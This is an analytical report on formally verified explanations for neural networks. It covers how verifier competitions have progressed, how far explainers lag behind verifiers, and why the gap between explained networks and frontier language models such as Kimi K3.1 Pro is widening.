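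The earlier minimum explanations for tabular data were for ordinary networks with at most 20 ReLUs. Most of the increase to 4,800 neurons comes from an architecture that is easier to verify because it is built from small networks that each take a single input. The output of each small network is a curve, and the verifier only has to find the curve's lowest point on an interval.

Even that requires a proof. When the developers replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, an explanation took 5 to 7 seconds on the two loan datasets. The verifier then confirmed only 31% of the explanations on one dataset and 25% on the other, presumably because the samples missed dips in some of the curves.

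### What happens when features interact

A purely additive model can't represent interactions, such as a loan amount that is risky only at a low income. Refaeli and colleagues therefore studied models with small networks that read two or more features. The loss from freeing one feature now depends on which others are free, so sorting the features no longer works. The verifier has to bound the loss for every combination of free features within each small network before the MILP solver can choose the features.

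They tested two versions on nine tabular datasets at a radius of 0.1. One has a small network for every pair of features and relies on the stricter form of sufficiency. The other has only a few pairs, in small separate groups, and gives true minimum explanations. Interactions made explanations much slower to compute, with varying gains in accuracy:

| Dataset | One feature per network | All pairs | Few pairs |
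|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1 s, 85.3% accurate | 131 s, 85.3% | 183 s, 85.3% |
| Repeat offending | 4 s, 66.5% | 26 s, 67.4% | 40 s, 68.0% |
| House prices | 6 s, 86.2% | 72 s, 88.9% | 50 s, 87.8% |

The largest model uses all pairs of the 30 breast cancer features. At the default layer sizes, its 465 small networks have 74,400 ReLUs and about 3 million parameters in total. An explanation took 127 seconds on average, compared with more than 3,000 seconds for deletion. The explanations included 4.0% of the features, slightly more than the 2.7% to 3.5% for deletion. A CNN-3 network has a third as many ReLUs, but its pixels all interact, so the verifier can't divide it into small networks like these.

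Refaeli and colleagues also compared their method with VeriX+ on income data, using the same models and verifier. Their method solved 9,665 of 9,769 inputs, with a median time of 18 seconds. VeriX+ solved 7,562, with a median time of 332 seconds on those, and its explanations were about the same size. Their method did better only because it could exploit the models' additive structure.

With few pairs, their method found smaller explanations than deletion on all nine datasets. On German credit data, it averaged 216 seconds, compared with 1,620 for the faster version of deletion. The paper says the method was slower only on house prices, but deletion in sensitivity order was also faster on the diabetes data, taking 59 seconds compared with the method's 69.

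General methods for finding minimum explanations did worse as the number of features grew. On the German credit data, with 20 features, testing all feature sets in order of size solved none of the 200 inputs within the time limit, and the hitting-set method solved 23. On house prices, with eight features, both methods finished on every input. Their explanations averaged 1.26 and 1.17 features, but true minimums would have given the same average, so at least one method didn't always find the minimum, possibly because the verifier left some queries undecided.

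The additive method also slows sharply as its networks take more features, because a group of s features has 2ˢ combinations to check. On bike rental data, an explanation took 243 seconds on average when each network had up to two features and 914 seconds with up to three. With up to four, only 31.8% of the inputs had a usable explanation within an hour.

To apply the method to an ordinary network, one can detect the network's most important interactions and train an additive model with only those. Refaeli and colleagues did this on two medical datasets, where explanations took about a minute. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on one and from 86.9% to 83.6% on the other. The proof also applies only to the additive model, whose predictions may have different explanations from the original network's.

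### Transformers, graph networks and prototypes

None of these networks is a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. The closest are the text classifiers that La Malfa and colleagues explained. Like transformers, these classifiers represent words as embeddings, but they process them with ordinary dense and convolutional layers.

The deletion algorithm also applies to transformers, but the queries would be harder to answer because attention layers multiply values that all depend on the input. The problem stays nonlinear even when the state of every ReLU is fixed, so the verifier needs other ways to bound these products.

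These studies also don't cover graph networks, where a feature could be the presence or absence of an edge, or prototype-based networks, which classify an input by its similarity to learned examples. ResNet-2B is a residual network, so its structure differs slightly from a plain stack of layers, but it is still a small image classifier.

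## How much larger are the networks that verifiers can check?

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition has about 13.6 million ReLUs, roughly 60 times as many as CNN-7, the largest network with published explanations. The best verifier solved every instance on this network. But each instance was a single query, whereas an explainer needs up to one query per feature, and many of those queries are close to the limit of what a verifier can prove.

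### What verifiers achieve on single queries

Developers of verifiers compare their tools every year at VNN-COMP. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost and that the developers choose their tools' settings before the final test sets become public. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Many of the properties are robustness queries like those an explainer sends, usually with every feature free. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

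α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give its results for each benchmark, including these (the time limits are averages per instance):

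| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
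| Binarized networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty here too. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input range into small pieces instead of splitting on ReLUs. The binarized networks are much smaller, but verifiers solved 36 instances only by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

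VGG-16 is a standard classifier of photographs with 13.6 million ReLUs, a figure calculated from its layer sizes. Its 18 instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them. If these proofs rule out every rival class, they also establish sufficient sets. A proof that lets one pixel vary shows that the other 50,175 pixels are sufficient, and a proof that lets every pixel vary shows that the empty set is sufficient. Neither explanation is useful, and an explainer has to find the point between these extremes where the prediction can first change.

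The most relevant benchmark for explainers has six CNN-7 networks, which certified training had made easier to verify. Before the competition, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 5% of these queries timed out, but 14% did for one wide network. The proposer then picked 60 instances, deliberately including many slow and unsolved ones. Given about six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 38, finding 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples.

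SuperSimple, a much simpler tool that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without branching, found 11 counterexamples on the same benchmark but no proofs. On these networks, a state-of-the-art verifier's extra work therefore went almost entirely into proofs.

### How much verifiers have improved

The competition's scores can't show progress from year to year because they are relative to the best tool in each edition and because the benchmarks change. One idea Ladner and colleagues list for future competitions is to include benchmarks designed to track progress.

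ACAS Xu gives a better comparison because the networks and properties have stayed the same since 2017. In the original experiments, verification took between seconds and days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within 116 seconds each. Faster hardware accounts for part of this improvement, but probably not all of it.

Growth in network size is harder to see. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that verifiers based on bound propagation had handled networks with up to a million neurons and more than thirty layers. The largest benchmark in the competition is still VGG-16, from 2022.

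### The largest verified transformers

The transformers with the best-documented results are tiny. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they divide a CIFAR-10 image into 4 or 16 patches. The perturbation radius is 1/255, or one level of brightness. The developers kept the networks small and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification feasible. The networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

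On these networks, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances, and the next two tools proved 111 and 70. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's developers had removed nearly all images for which an attack succeeds, so they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. A program that always answered "proved" would probably have achieved the same score. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

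Some of the image generators in the competition are also transformers, and the smallest network in that set has about 500,000 parameters. Since α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 instances, it probably verified a transformer several times larger than the CIFAR-10 ones. But only five numbers control the generated image, so the verifier can divide the input space in a way that would be impossible if thousands of pixels could vary.

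For text, the competition uses a transformer language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks a small classifier with 128 ReLUs that takes this list as input. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these instances, but the proofs don't cover the language model.

Researchers have also verified text transformers directly. Bonaert and colleagues published DeepT in 2021 to certify what *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) calls large transformers. In 2026, Duong and colleagues proposed ZonoGPT as a step towards verifying large GPT models. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contain no GPT models.

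### Why an explainer reaches less far than its verifier

An explainer takes much longer than a single verification query because it runs many of them. The deletion algorithm runs one query per feature, so with 1,000 features and a limit of 60 seconds per query, it can take up to 60,000 seconds, or 16.7 hours. In practice many queries finish early, and timeouts account for most of the running time. If 900 queries take one second each and 100 time out, the run takes a little under two hours, and 87% of that time goes to queries that end without a result.

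For VGG-16, testing the 50,176 pixels one at a time could take 1.9 years at the competition's average limit of 20 minutes per query. Binary search would reduce the number of queries, but finding a minimal explanation that contains a tenth of the pixels would still take more than 5,000 queries and up to 70 days.

The queries also become harder as the algorithm proceeds. Suppose a network has 1,000 features and a margin of 10 on the given input. Freeing a feature lowers the true worst-case margin by 0.3, but the verifier's bound falls by 0.45 because it is loose. A query with all features free is easy because the true margin falls to −290 and an attack will find a counterexample. With all features free at a fiftieth of the radius, the query is also easy because the bound is still 1, which proves the prediction safe.

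The deletion algorithm ends up between these two cases. It frees 22 features, which leaves a bound of 0.1. With any 23rd feature free, the bound is −0.35 but the true margin is still 3.1, so the bound is too loose to give a proof, and no counterexample exists. The verifier cannot decide any of the remaining 978 queries without branching.

A complete verifier could free 11 more features, but it would have to prove the margin positive as its true minimum shrinks from 3.1 to 0.1. It would then need a counterexample for each of the other 967 features. Freeing a 34th feature lowers the minimum margin to only −0.2, so a counterexample exists only where nearly every free feature is close to its worst value. Real networks aren't this regular, but the deletion algorithm also pushes their margins toward zero because it keeps freeing features as long as the proofs succeed.

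The results for CNN-7 fit this pattern. With all pixels free, α,β-CROWN left 7% of queries undecided on the standard CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 2/255, and 1% on the one with a radius of 8/255. De Palma and colleagues computed standard explanations for a CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, and 71% of the pixels remained undecided. The comparison is not exact, because they used a radius of 16/255 and a time limit of 60 seconds instead of 1,000.

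Proving that an explanation is minimal also requires the verifier to decide every query. If it has a 99% chance of deciding each query, and the queries are independent, its chance of deciding all of 1,000 queries is about 1 in 23,000. At 99.9% per query the chance is 37%, and at 99.99% it is 90%. Real queries are not independent, since hard ones tend to occur together, but a verifier that solves 94% of competition instances can still be far too unreliable. Retrying the undecided features at the end may help a little, because more features are free by then, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

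Wrong answers also matter, because a false proof can lead an explainer to free a feature that had to stay fixed, and the final set may then no longer be sufficient. In a competition, a false proof only loses points on one instance. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result or missing counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94.

### Do explainers improve as verifiers do?

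Verifiers now scale better, according to two 2026 papers on neural additive models. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* refers to "rapid scalability improvements", and Refaeli and colleagues describe verifiers as substantially more scalable and effective than before. These improvements may not carry over fully to explainers. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* also reports that explainers for ordinary networks remain limited to relatively small models because the number of queries grows with the number of features.

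Faster queries make an explainer faster. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team reported that a new technique could cut the total running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers. An explainer that gained as much on each query would save the same share of its running time. But if query time grows exponentially with network size, halving it allows only a slightly larger network.

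Explainers can lag even when they use up-to-date verification methods. De Palma and colleagues use an implementation of α,β-CROWN's bounding methods in FaVeX, but many of CNN-7's pixels remained undecided.

Verifiers may become quicker to build. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to write Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck placed second in 2026 and solved 3,108 instances in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. But it mostly combines known techniques, so its success is stronger evidence that AI can reproduce the state of the art than that AI can advance it.

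The dates at which each kind of tool reached a given size give a rough test of the expectation:

| Network | Verifiers | Explainers |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | 2017, with some instances unfinished | 2023, mostly minimal explanations |
| More than 100,000 neurons | by 2021, up to a million | 2022, sufficient sets for 106,416 ReLUs |
| VGG-16, 13.6 million ReLUs | all 18 instances by 2026 | none |
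| Vision transformers, up to 76,000 parameters | 123 of 200 instances by 2026 | none |

Explainers reached ACAS Xu about six years after verifiers did, but they reached networks with more than 100,000 neurons after a year or two. Much of this difference probably comes from the weaker guarantee given for the larger networks. In 2022, Wu and colleagues gave up minimality, which let them rely on linear bounds, a technique that had already worked on large networks. Explainers can follow verifiers fairly quickly in this way, as long as the explanation has to be sufficient but not minimal.

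Minimal explanations have scaled to larger networks much more slowly than verification has. For residual networks with millions of parameters, complete verifiers now solve 80% to 90% of the selected instances within 100 seconds each. The largest image classifiers with well-documented minimal explanations have about 100 ReLUs, a third as many as the ACAS Xu networks that verifiers first checked in 2017.

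## How far are explained networks from frontier models, and is the distance shrinking?

Kimi K3.1 Pro, apparently the largest language model whose parameters anyone can download, has about 163,000 times as many parameters as CNN-7, the largest network with proven explanations. Those explanations are proven sufficient but not proven minimal. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 18 million times as many parameters as the largest network with well-documented minimal explanations, and this gap has grown since 2019 whether one counts parameters, active parameters or neurons. Whether the gap for sufficient explanations has grown or shrunk depends on what one counts and which models one compares.

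### Which model to compare with

Most developers of closed models don't publish parameter counts, so the comparison has to rely on open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download. One of the largest is Mistral Large 4, whose weights came out in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral (2026) reports that it has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token (a word or a piece of a word). The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

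Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger still, with about 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A developer's own tests deserve some caution, but the model seems close enough to the best closed models to use as a reference for frontier size, though those models could be larger or smaller.

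The last two columns show how many times as many parameters each language model has:

| Guarantee | Largest explained network | Parameters | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient within a radius | CNN-7 | 17.2 million | 61,000 | 163,000 |
| Minimal within a radius | FC-50x2 | 157,000 | 6.7 million | 18 million |
| Minimal over the whole domain | Two MNIST digits, 2019 | 15,700 | 67 million | 178 million |
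| Minimum within a box of similar words | Text classifiers | up to 18,000 | 58 million | 156 million |
| Minimum over the whole domain | Tabular data, 2019 | under 1,000 | over 1 billion | over 2.8 billion |

Some larger networks might belong in the second row. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Bassan and colleagues, which has about 4.2 million parameters, would reduce the factor for K3.1 Pro to 667,000 if its explanations are minimal. The additive models of Refaeli and colleagues have up to 3 million parameters, but their structure makes them much easier to explain than ordinary networks. FC-50x2 is already a generous choice because it has 100 ReLUs, and De Palma and colleagues say earlier tools could compute minimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60.

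These tools mostly explain image classifiers, so Mistral Large 4's vision encoder, which processes images, may be a fairer comparison than the whole language model. The encoder alone has 1.6 billion parameters, 93 times as many as CNN-7.

### How both sides have grown

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. That was about 95,500 times as many as the 15,700 in the network whose classifications of handwritten digits Ignatiev and colleagues explained. Since every minimal explanation is also sufficient, this factor is the starting point for both guarantees, sufficiency and minimality.

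From GPT-2 to K3.1 Pro, the number of parameters grew by a factor of about 1,900. The largest network with sufficient sets grew by a factor of 1,100, and the largest with minimal explanations by a factor of 10. Over seven and a half years, these increases average 2.7 times a year for the language models, 2.5 times for sufficient sets and 1.4 times for minimal explanations.

Even the factor of 10 overstates the progress, because the 2019 explanations hold for every possible image, while those for FC-50x2 on CIFAR-10 hold only if each free pixel changes by at most two of 256 brightness levels. The 2019 network is still the largest ordinary ReLU network in the record with minimal explanations over the whole domain, so for such explanations the gap to frontier models has widened by the full factor of 1,900.

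Parameter counts are a poor guide to how difficult a query is, so it helps to compare neurons too. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with the same parameter counts as K3.1 Pro, is documented well enough for this. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper about running the model efficiently, reports that the router sends each token to 16 of 896 experts and that two further experts process every token. Each expert has 3,072 hidden neurons, so a token passes through 55,296 in each expert layer. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 93 layers in the released configuration. If every layer has experts, a token passes through about 5.1 million neurons in total. Nearly all the layers must have experts, because the weights of 896 experts in each of 93 layers add up to 2.75 trillion, almost the entire model.

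GPT-2 has 48 layers with 6,400 such neurons each, or about 307,000 per token. The explained networks have 20 ReLUs in 2019, and 230,000 (sufficient) or 100 (minimal) in 2026. The next table shows how the factor between frontier and explained networks has changed on each measure, including one with a different language model for 2019, Google's T5, which had 11 billion parameters:

| What is counted | 2019 | 2026, sufficient | 2026, minimal |
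|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, GPT-2 and K3.1 Pro | 95,500 | 163,000 (up 1.7-fold) | 18 million (up 190-fold) |
| Parameters, GPT-2 and Mistral Large 4 | 95,500 | 61,000 (down 1.6-fold) | 6.7 million (up 70-fold) |
| Parameters, T5 and K3.1 Pro | 701,000 | 163,000 (down 4.3-fold) | 18 million (up 25-fold) |
| Active parameters, GPT-2 and K3.1 Pro | 95,500 | 6,000 (down 16-fold) | 662,000 (up 7-fold) |
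| Neurons for one token, GPT-2 and K3 | 15,400 | 22 (down 690-fold) | 51,000 (up 3.3-fold) |
| Neurons for the longest prompt, GPT-2 and K3 | 15.7 million | 22 million (up 1.4-fold) | 51 billion (up 3,300-fold) |

For minimal explanations, the gap has widened in every row. Counting Bassan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network would change some rows. From GPT-2 to K3.1 Pro, the gap in total parameters would still have widened by a factor of 7, but the gap in active parameters would have narrowed.

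For sufficient sets, whether the distance appears to be shrinking or growing depends on the choice between two language models released within weeks of each other. That makes the trend too weak to count as convergence or divergence.

The rows with a large reduction need qualification. Counting only active parameters is fair if the router picks the same experts for every allowed input, which a verifier would first have to prove. The 690-fold reduction for a single token is partly due to the design of the explained networks, since CNN-7 has about 75 parameters per ReLU and the 2019 network had almost 800. A guarantee also has to cover the whole prompt, which is rarely a single token. If GPT-2 and K3 get prompts of the same length, the reduction is still 690-fold. But GPT-2 could read at most 1,024 tokens, while K3 accepts a million, and with the longest prompts each accepts, the gap has widened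 slightly.

Average growth rates also don't show when the growth happened. Most of the increase for sufficient sets came in a single step in 2022, when Wu and colleagues gave up minimality and reached 106,416 ReLUs. The record has about doubled since. The frontier has grown unevenly too. Google's research model Switch Transformer already had 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, and GPT-3, from 2020, used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, which is more than K3.1 Pro uses per token.

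If frontier models stopped growing at 2.8 trillion parameters and explained networks kept growing at their average rates since 2019, explained networks would reach that size in about 13 more years for sufficient sets and about 54 for minimal explanations. Each rate is based on only two data points, so these numbers are useful mainly for showing how large the gap is.

### Products, softmax and routers

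A frontier model of CNN-7's size would still be harder to explain than CNN-7, because fixing the state of every ReLU makes CNN-7 linear but leaves a transformer nonlinear. De Palma and colleagues therefore call further advances in verification a prerequisite for explaining other architectures at scale.

Much of the difficulty comes from multiplication. Suppose one part of a network computes x and another computes 1 − x, for x between 0 and 1, and the next layer multiplies the two. The product is never larger than 0.25, but interval bounds allow values up to 1. Splitting the range of x in half lowers this bound to 0.5, and splitting it into quarters lowers it to 0.375. With an even number n of equal pieces, the bound is 0.25 + 1/(2n), so proving that the product stays below 0.26 takes more than 50 pieces. Linear bounds are tighter than interval bounds, but a curved function is only approximately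 linear on any piece, so splitting generally tightens the bounds without making them exact.

Attention, the part of a transformer that lets tokens influence one another, contains many such products. It gives every token a score for each earlier token, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and averages the tokens' values with those weights. Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the total, so the weights add up to 1.

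For two tokens with scores between −1 and 1, each attention weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have the value 1, their weighted average is always 1. A verifier that bounds the two weights separately ignores that they add up to 1, so it can only show that the average lies between 0.24 and 1.76. As with the two identical neurons in the first section, the bounds may be too loose to prove that a safe prediction is safe.

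K3 uses attention over all earlier tokens in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 keep a fixed-size memory that they update with every token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*. This design reduces the computation needed to process long prompts, but it may not make them easier to verify, because looseness in the bounds can build up from one update to the next.

The neurons in K3's experts multiply values as well. Each one computes two weighted sums, g and u, and outputs

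4 tanh(g/4) · σ(g) · 25 tanh(u/25),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The output always stays between −100 and 100, so a verifier at least has a bound to start from. But there is no counterpart to the two linear pieces of a ReLU. The comparison by neurons in the table above therefore probably makes K3 look easier than it is.

The router adds a discrete choice by picking 16 of 896 experts for every token in every layer with experts. There are about 7 × 10³³ ways to make each choice. When features are free to vary, some tokens may go to different experts than on the given input, and the verifier has to bound those experts too. In the worst case, it has to consider all 896, which raises the number of neurons per token from 5.1 million to about 257 million. If the allowed changes are small enough, most choices will stay the same, but the verifier still has to prove that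 each one does.

### Words have no brightness

Image explainers can handle bigger networks in large part because a perturbation radius limits how much each pixel can change. Text has no obvious equivalent, since a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. One option is to list the substitutes allowed for each word. If ten words can change and each has 15 substitutes, there are 16¹⁰ versions of the text, or about a trillion. Running the network on each is infeasible, so a verifier would have to bound the network's outputs for all of them at once.

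La Malfa and colleagues did this by drawing a box around the embeddings of similar words, using five numbers per word. K3 uses 7,168 numbers per token, as *GC-MoE K3* shows. A prompt of 21 tokens therefore has 150,528 input values, as many as one of the VGG-16 photographs in the verification competition. Almost all points in a box with that many dimensions correspond to no token, but the proof still has to cover them. De Palma and colleagues expect that verifiers and explainers may both need substantial changes because language is discrete.

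Long prompts also need more queries. On CNN-7, FaVeX spent about 6.4 seconds per pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. At the same rate per token, a prompt of 10,000 tokens would take about 18 hours and a prompt of a million tokens about 74 days, even if K3 were no harder to verify than CNN-7.

A user can reduce the number of queries by treating whole sentences or documents as single features. A question about 50 documents would then have 50 features, fewer than in any of the image experiments. The explanation would show which documents were enough to determine the answer, which may be what the user wants to know. Each query becomes harder, though, because letting one document vary means letting thousands of tokens vary at once, and it isn't clear what text the varied document should be allowed to contain.

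### What has to stay the same in a generated answer?

For a classifier, sufficiency means that the class stays the same. For a language model, which produces text, someone has to define what counts as the same answer. The simplest rule is that every token must stay the same, but this makes "Yes, the contract is valid" and "Yes, it is valid" different answers. The explanation then has to include whatever in the prompt led to one wording rather than the other, so it would probably contain most of the prompt.

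Once a verifier has proved that the first token of a language model's answer can't change, it can treat that token as fixed when it checks the second. Bassan, Amir and colleagues used this approach for sequences of decisions. With it, an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds of queries, each on one pass through the model. Each round has to rule out every other token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, whereas a digit classifier has nine rival classes. The procedure assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Most deployed models choose at random among likely tokens, so an explainer would also have to fix the random numbers.

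Allowing different wordings makes the explanation more useful but harder to prove. No formula defines when two texts mean the same thing, and the verifier would have to follow every text that the model might produce. If two tokens are possible at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts. The problem is worse for models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, because even a yes-or-no answer depends on reasoning that can take many forms without changing the conclusion.

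If the model must immediately answer "yes" or "no", the task becomes ordinary binary classification. An explainer can then use the standard definition, but it still has to handle attention, routers and the model's size.

### Training that helps the verifier

The CNN-7 results also depend on certified training, which kept the verifier's bounds tight. De Palma and colleagues trained the small networks, FC-10x2 and FC-50x2, with ℓ₁ regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes many of them towards zero. This generally makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, and so easier to verify.

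Developers train frontier models to predict text, follow instructions and solve problems, and training for these goals doesn't keep a verifier's bounds tight. Certified training requires computing such bounds throughout training, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. It isn't currently practical for a model with trillions of parameters and no good bounds on its attention layers. It would therefore be fairer to compare frontier models with explained networks that had ordinary training, which are much smaller than CNN-7.

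### Could explainers catch up?

More hardware might narrow the gap, because explainers have used very little so far. De Palma and colleagues gave each experiment one graphics processor, six processor cores and 20 GB of memory. Their verifier already works on up to 2,000 branches at once, and a well-funded team could use thousands of processors. This would help with queries that can run in parallel, but much less with a single hard query, because each additional ReLU the verifier has to split can double the number of branches. If every split doubles it, a thousand times as much hardware allows about ten more splits.

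Better algorithms have also produced large gains in a short time. FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as binary search on FC-50x2. If runtime grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, four successive speedups of this size would offset the 61,000-fold difference in size between CNN-7 and Mistral Large 4. But the speedup was much smaller on CNN-7 itself, and so far gains have been smallest on the networks that are hardest to explain.

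The growth in runtime does not reflect much of the added difficulty of explaining larger networks, because each query is limited to 60 seconds. On MNIST, an explanation took 21 seconds for a network with 20 ReLUs and 4,447 seconds for CNN-7, which is 210 times as long for a network with more than 8,000 times as many ReLUs. If every query timed out, the explainer would test all 784 pixels in about 13 hours and return the whole image.

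Larger networks aren't always harder to explain. On traffic signs, FC-50x2 had smaller explanations than FC-10x2 (287 pixels compared with 352), even though it has five times as many ReLUs and the radius was twice as large. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the larger network is more robust. If robustness often improved with size, it would offset some of the added difficulty. But one pair of networks, with 20 and 100 ReLUs, is weak evidence about models with trillions of parameters.

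A good enough verifier would make it practical to find sufficient sets and minimal explanations, even in the worst case. Minimum explanations can require exponentially many queries, so even a verifier that answered each one instantly would not be enough. According to Refaeli and colleagues, this is true even of additive models with limited interactions, unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case, but in experiments so far, the search for minimum explanations has stalled on the smallest networks.

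The most serious argument against convergence is that explainers have reached larger networks by giving weaker results. They first limited how far features could change, then gave up proof of minimality, and on CNN-7 also left many pixels undecided. Each concession allowed a jump in network size that faster solvers alone had not delivered, and few concessions are left. Reducing the allowed change further would leave a guarantee that covers almost nothing, and an explainer that replaces the proof with a statistical estimate, as Anchors does, is no longer a formal explainer.

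Frontier models are still growing. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, from Prothom Alo, reports that the largest Chinese models before K3 had 1.6 trillion parameters and that another company, MiniMax, was developing one with 2.7 trillion. Cost could slow this growth, but if the projection above is right, minimal explanations would still be decades behind even if growth stopped completely.

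On this evidence, the networks that receive minimal explanations are falling further behind frontier models in size, and those that receive sufficient sets are at best keeping pace, mostly because explainers have changed what they prove. To catch up, explainers would need a method that produces tight bounds for attention layers, or frontier models that developers design with verification in mind. De Palma and colleagues suggest research on training methods that combine good performance with formal explanations, though for networks far smaller than a language model.

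Explaining a small part of a large model is already feasible. The verification competition includes a classifier with 128 ReLUs that takes as input 30 numbers computed by a language model. It is about as large as FC-50x2 and has far fewer features, so today's tools could probably find minimal explanations for it. But each explanation would be a subset of the 30 numbers and would prove nothing about which words in the sentence produced them.
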